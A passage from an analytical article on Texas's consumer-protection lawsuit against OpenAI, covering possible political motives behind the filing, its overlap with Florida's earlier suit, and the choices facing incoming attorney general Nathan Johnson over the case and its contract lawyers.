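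Two documents could help separate these explanations: the notice Texas sent OpenAI, if it sent one, and the letter the attorney general must send the Legislature about any contingent-fee contract. If Texas hired Keller for this case in June or July, it was probably preparing the suit well before Musk's donation and the last weeks of the campaign. A contract signed in mid-October would suggest a rushed filing, but would not show whether the election or the other states' suits caused the rush.

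Politics is a much weaker explanation for the claims themselves. Florida had made nearly all of the DTPA allegations in June, and Paxton's race cannot explain why Florida sued. Musk is indirectly connected to Florida's evidence, because Florida cited press accounts of his lawsuit against OpenAI, including a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. But that testimony came out in court, and any state could have used it. Paxton's motives also don't affect whether OpenAI misled Texans about ChatGPT.

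### The next attorney general

Paxton lost his Senate race. Democrats won every statewide office in Texas on November 3 (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). Nathan Johnson will take over the attorney general's office and the OpenAI case in January 2027. He beat Republican Mayes Middleton and will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*).

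Johnson has said he will review all of Paxton's lawsuits, but he has apparently not announced a plan for this one. If he continues it, OpenAI will find it harder to portray the suit as a favor to Musk or a campaign stunt, because a Democrat with no part in Paxton's race will have judged it worth pursuing.

He would also have a reason to coordinate with Florida. Its suit is almost five months older, so a Florida court may be the first to rule on whether Section 230 protects ChatGPT's replies or whether Altman must defend himself in a distant state. Those rulings would not bind a Texas judge, but they would help Johnson decide which shared claims to keep. The two states could also ask OpenAI for many of the same documents.

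Johnson will also have to decide whether to keep the private lawyers. One of them, Tony Buzbee, defended Paxton at his impeachment trial, which may make him an awkward choice for a Democratic successor. Replacing Keller would be more disruptive because his firm has worked on the claims for both states. The firm could keep representing Florida while the Texas office started over with lawyers new to the case.
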